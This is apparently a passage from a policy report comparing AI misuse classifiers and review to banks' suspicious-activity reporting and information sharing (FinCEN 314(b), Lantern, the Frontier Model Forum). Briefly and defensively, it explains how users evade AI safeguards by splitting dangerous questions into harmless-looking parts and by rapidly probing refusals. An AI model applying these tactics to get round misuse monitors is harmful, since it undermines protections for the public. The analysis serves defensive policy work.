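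The possibility of a catastrophe also raises the average harm from a missed request, though by less than the full harm of the catastrophe. Suppose an attack would do 10 billion times as much harm as a needless review, but only one in 1,000 missed requests would lead to an attack, because most people who ask lack the skill or the will. The average miss would then do 10 million times as much harm as a needless review. By the threshold rule, the company should review any exchange with more than about a one in 10 million chance of being misuse.

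In the example of ten million exchanges, the classifier missed ten of the 100 harmful requests, so each unflagged exchange had about a one in a million chance of being misuse. Under the rule, the company would therefore have to review all ten million.

No company has enough people to review every exchange. Suppose a company's reviewers can read only 5,090 exchanges, the number the classifier flags. If they read the flagged exchanges, they will see 90 of the 100 harmful requests. If the company flags everything and they read 5,090 exchanges at random, they have about a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful request.

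The simple threshold rule ignores the limit on how many exchanges reviewers can read. When the number of reviewers is fixed, reading one exchange means leaving another unread, so they should start with the ones most likely to be dangerous. If the feared catastrophe were ten times worse, that order would stay the same for requests of the same kind, but there would be more reason to hire reviewers or build a better classifier. Overloading the existing reviewers would also be even more dangerous.

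The size of the harm matters when reviewers decide which kinds of misuse to look at first. A request with a 0.1% chance of causing a million units of harm has an expected harm of 1,000 units, while one with a 50% chance of causing 100 units has an expected harm of 50. Reviewers should read the first request before the second, but a model trained, as the banks' models are, to predict which cases end in a report might rank them the other way around.

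The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that overly broad definitions of a reportable incident would produce so many reports that they hide the urgent ones. It wants institutions to build their capacity to respond along with any duty to report, and suggests voluntary sharing for near misses. The Forum's members benefit from narrow definitions because they would have to file the reports, but reviewers' limited time supports the same conclusion.

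### How offenders adapt

Launderers can get around a fixed rule such as the $10,000 limit for cash reports, and according to Takáts this weakness led to the SAR. "Suspicion" was deliberately left vague so that launderers couldn't rely on staying below a known limit and banks would have to keep learning how laundering works. But the vagueness also leaves honest banks unsure whether they have reported enough, which is one reason for defensive filing.

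AI users can split a dangerous question into parts that look harmless, much as launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Banks respond by adding up a customer's transactions over days or weeks, and an AI company can look at a whole conversation or account. This strengthens the lesson that a monitor should not judge each event by itself.

Some kinds of AI misuse are harder to disguise than a deposit. A launderer loses almost nothing by depositing $8,900 instead of $9,500. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the answers to contain them, however innocent the questions look, so an AI company can check its model's answers as well as the questions.

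An attacker can test an AI system much faster than a launderer can test a bank's monitoring. A launderer may never find out whether the bank filed a report, but a chatbot user sees a refusal within seconds and can try again. Secret criteria therefore protect an AI company for less time than they protect a bank. The company can respond by retraining its classifier and reviewing accounts with long runs of refusals, but it has to move faster than banks that need months to approve new settings.

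### Keeping classifier criteria private

Developers of monitoring systems have good reasons to keep some details private. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* withheld most of its test prompts, partly to stop anyone from tailoring a product to the test, but included representative examples. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the human rights risks of a program for sharing signs of child abuse, warned that openness about the program could help offenders manipulate it. BSR suggested sharing some details with the public and others only with a selected group.

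This secrecy harms honest users. A toxicologist who doesn't know why the classifier blocked a question can't easily rephrase it and may give up on the whole subject. Outsiders also can't check whether the criteria are unfair to some groups.

Secrecy can also go further than necessary. For example, banks that worried about revealing a SAR were unsure how to explain even a delayed payment or a closed account. Morrison Foerster's *Banks May Discuss Suspicious Activity With Customers Without Compromising SAR Confidentiality* advises them to revise customer scripts that tell staff to say nothing by default.

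How secret a classifier's criteria should be depends on how much harm each missed request does. Suppose publishing the exact criteria would let honest users avoid 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals. At the earlier figure of 5 units of harm each, that would prevent 10,000 units. Suppose it would also let attackers get ten more harmful requests through, at 999 units each. That would add 9,990 units of harm, so the two effects would almost cancel out. If each miss did 10 million units of harm, one extra miss would outweigh the whole benefit to honest users. If each did 50 units, as a minor scam might, the company should publish the criteria.

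A company can also compromise by withholding from users only the details that would help an attacker and showing everything to an outside auditor.

### Information sharing between American banks

A criminal who uses several banks can look harmless at each one. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (2026) gives the example of a "mule" account, which scammers use to move stolen money. One bank sees a customer send a large payment to someone new, and another sees an account receive money from strangers. Either could be innocent, but together they suggest a scam.

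Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets financial institutions voluntarily share such information. Both institutions must be registered with FinCEN, and if both follow the rules, a "safe harbor" protects them from liability for sharing. Two of FinCEN's annual reviews, including the *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), show how much institutions use the program.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
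| Registered institutions | 7,790 | over 7,200 |
| Institutions that mentioned 314(b) in a SAR | 1,300 | over 1,690 |
| SARs that mentioned 314(b) | over 26,400 | over 65,480 |
| Terrorism-related SARs that mentioned 314(b) | 42 | over 80 |

The number of SARs mentioning the program more than doubled in two years, although fewer institutions were registered. They still made up only about 1.4% of all SARs in fiscal 2025. These counts understate the program's benefits, because a bank may learn from another bank that a customer is innocent and file nothing.

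On June 12, 2026, FinCEN published guidance to encourage banks to share more information. Banks can share information about suspected fraud without first identifying any laundered money. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, they can share alerts from their monitoring software, even while a transaction is happening. They can also discuss and file a joint SAR, but otherwise still can't reveal that a SAR exists. Fraud already seems to be the information-sharing program's main use. Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, reported that less than half of what banks share concerns money laundering or terrorist financing.

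The legal protection for sharing information is less certain than FinCEN's guidance suggests. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) notes that the statute mentions only terrorism and money laundering. FinCEN reasons that fraud is covered because its proceeds can be laundered. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer and former bank regulator, told American Banker that no court had tested the protection. A later administration could rewrite the guidance. Sharing with a foreign bank is not protected unless that bank is also covered by the American rules, which is a serious gap when criminals move money abroad.

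The program also depends on somebody becoming suspicious. Suppose a drug dealer makes two cash deposits of $9,500 every three weeks at each of four banks. Together the banks would receive eight deposits, but no single bank would receive the three needed to trigger the rule described earlier, so none would have an alert or a reason to contact the others. A joint monitoring system like the Dutch one that Redhead described could find him, but it would also have to combine the records of millions of innocent customers.

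Sharing information can also spread mistakes. A bank can use shared information to decide whether to open or keep an account, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. Suppose a customer has a 0.1% chance of being a launderer, and an alert at Bank A multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the chance to about 2%. Bank B closes the customer's account only because of A's alert. If Bank C treats the alert and the closure as independent warnings, it will multiply the odds by 400 and put the chance at about 29%. Bank C could then close the customer's account too, even though both warnings came from the same alert.

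### Lantern

Technology companies share information about child sexual abuse through Lantern, a program launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. When one company finds abuse, it can share a "signal", such as a web address, a digital fingerprint of an image, or details of an account. Other companies then check whether the same offender or material appears on their own services.

By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, including three financial institutions, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Members shared 983,602 signals that year and reported taking action against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. TikTok joined in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Joins Child-Harm Protection Platform Lantern* (2026).

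In one case, Meta investigated a man who was producing child abuse material, and it shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of such material. The payments alone would have been hard to recognize as related to child abuse, which shows why it can help to combine payment data with written evidence like Meta's.

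Lantern's rules make it harder for one company's mistake to spread. According to BSR, members must manually review signals from others and find a violation of their own policies before acting. Lantern doesn't ban anyone automatically. Members must also refuse contributions from government agencies.

The program can give companies feedback that banks rarely get. When Meta shared signals about a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to be blackmailing girls, some of the signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, which gave the two companies more confidence in those removals. The Tech Coalition plans to collect more data on such matches.

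Lantern's members choose what to share and report, so its totals are a minimum and don't show how common abuse is. Only 6,941 of the signals in 2025, or 0.7%, were account details, which are often the most direct way to find an offender on another service. Signals also become less useful as offenders change their methods, or when other companies have already found the same activity. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse or related tools, up from 327 in 2024. All of them came from social media companies, and the Tech Coalition wants more from companies that offer AI products.

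### What AI companies share with each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about threats to AI safety. The participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading developers.

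The agreement mostly covers methods of attack rather than individual users. It allows companies to share information about "potential threat actors", but a person banned for describing a school shooting doesn't clearly fit any of its categories. That person can try another company's chatbot, where nobody knows about the ban. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account with the same company.

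Sharing methods is easier to justify than sharing names. If a company wrongly warns others about a jailbreak, their engineers waste some time. If it wrongly warns them about a person, that person could lose access to every major chatbot, and other companies might read their private conversations about mental illness or violence. By the threshold rule, a company should need much stronger evidence to share a name than to share a method. Lantern's requirement that each company find a violation itself before acting would also be a sensible protection.

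Sharing would still leave larger gaps than it does in banking. Large sums of money usually have to pass through a regulated institution, but people can run freely available AI models on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation. A user banned by every company could switch to one of these models. Sharing would therefore help most against misuse that requires the strongest models, as long as those models are available only through companies that monitor them.
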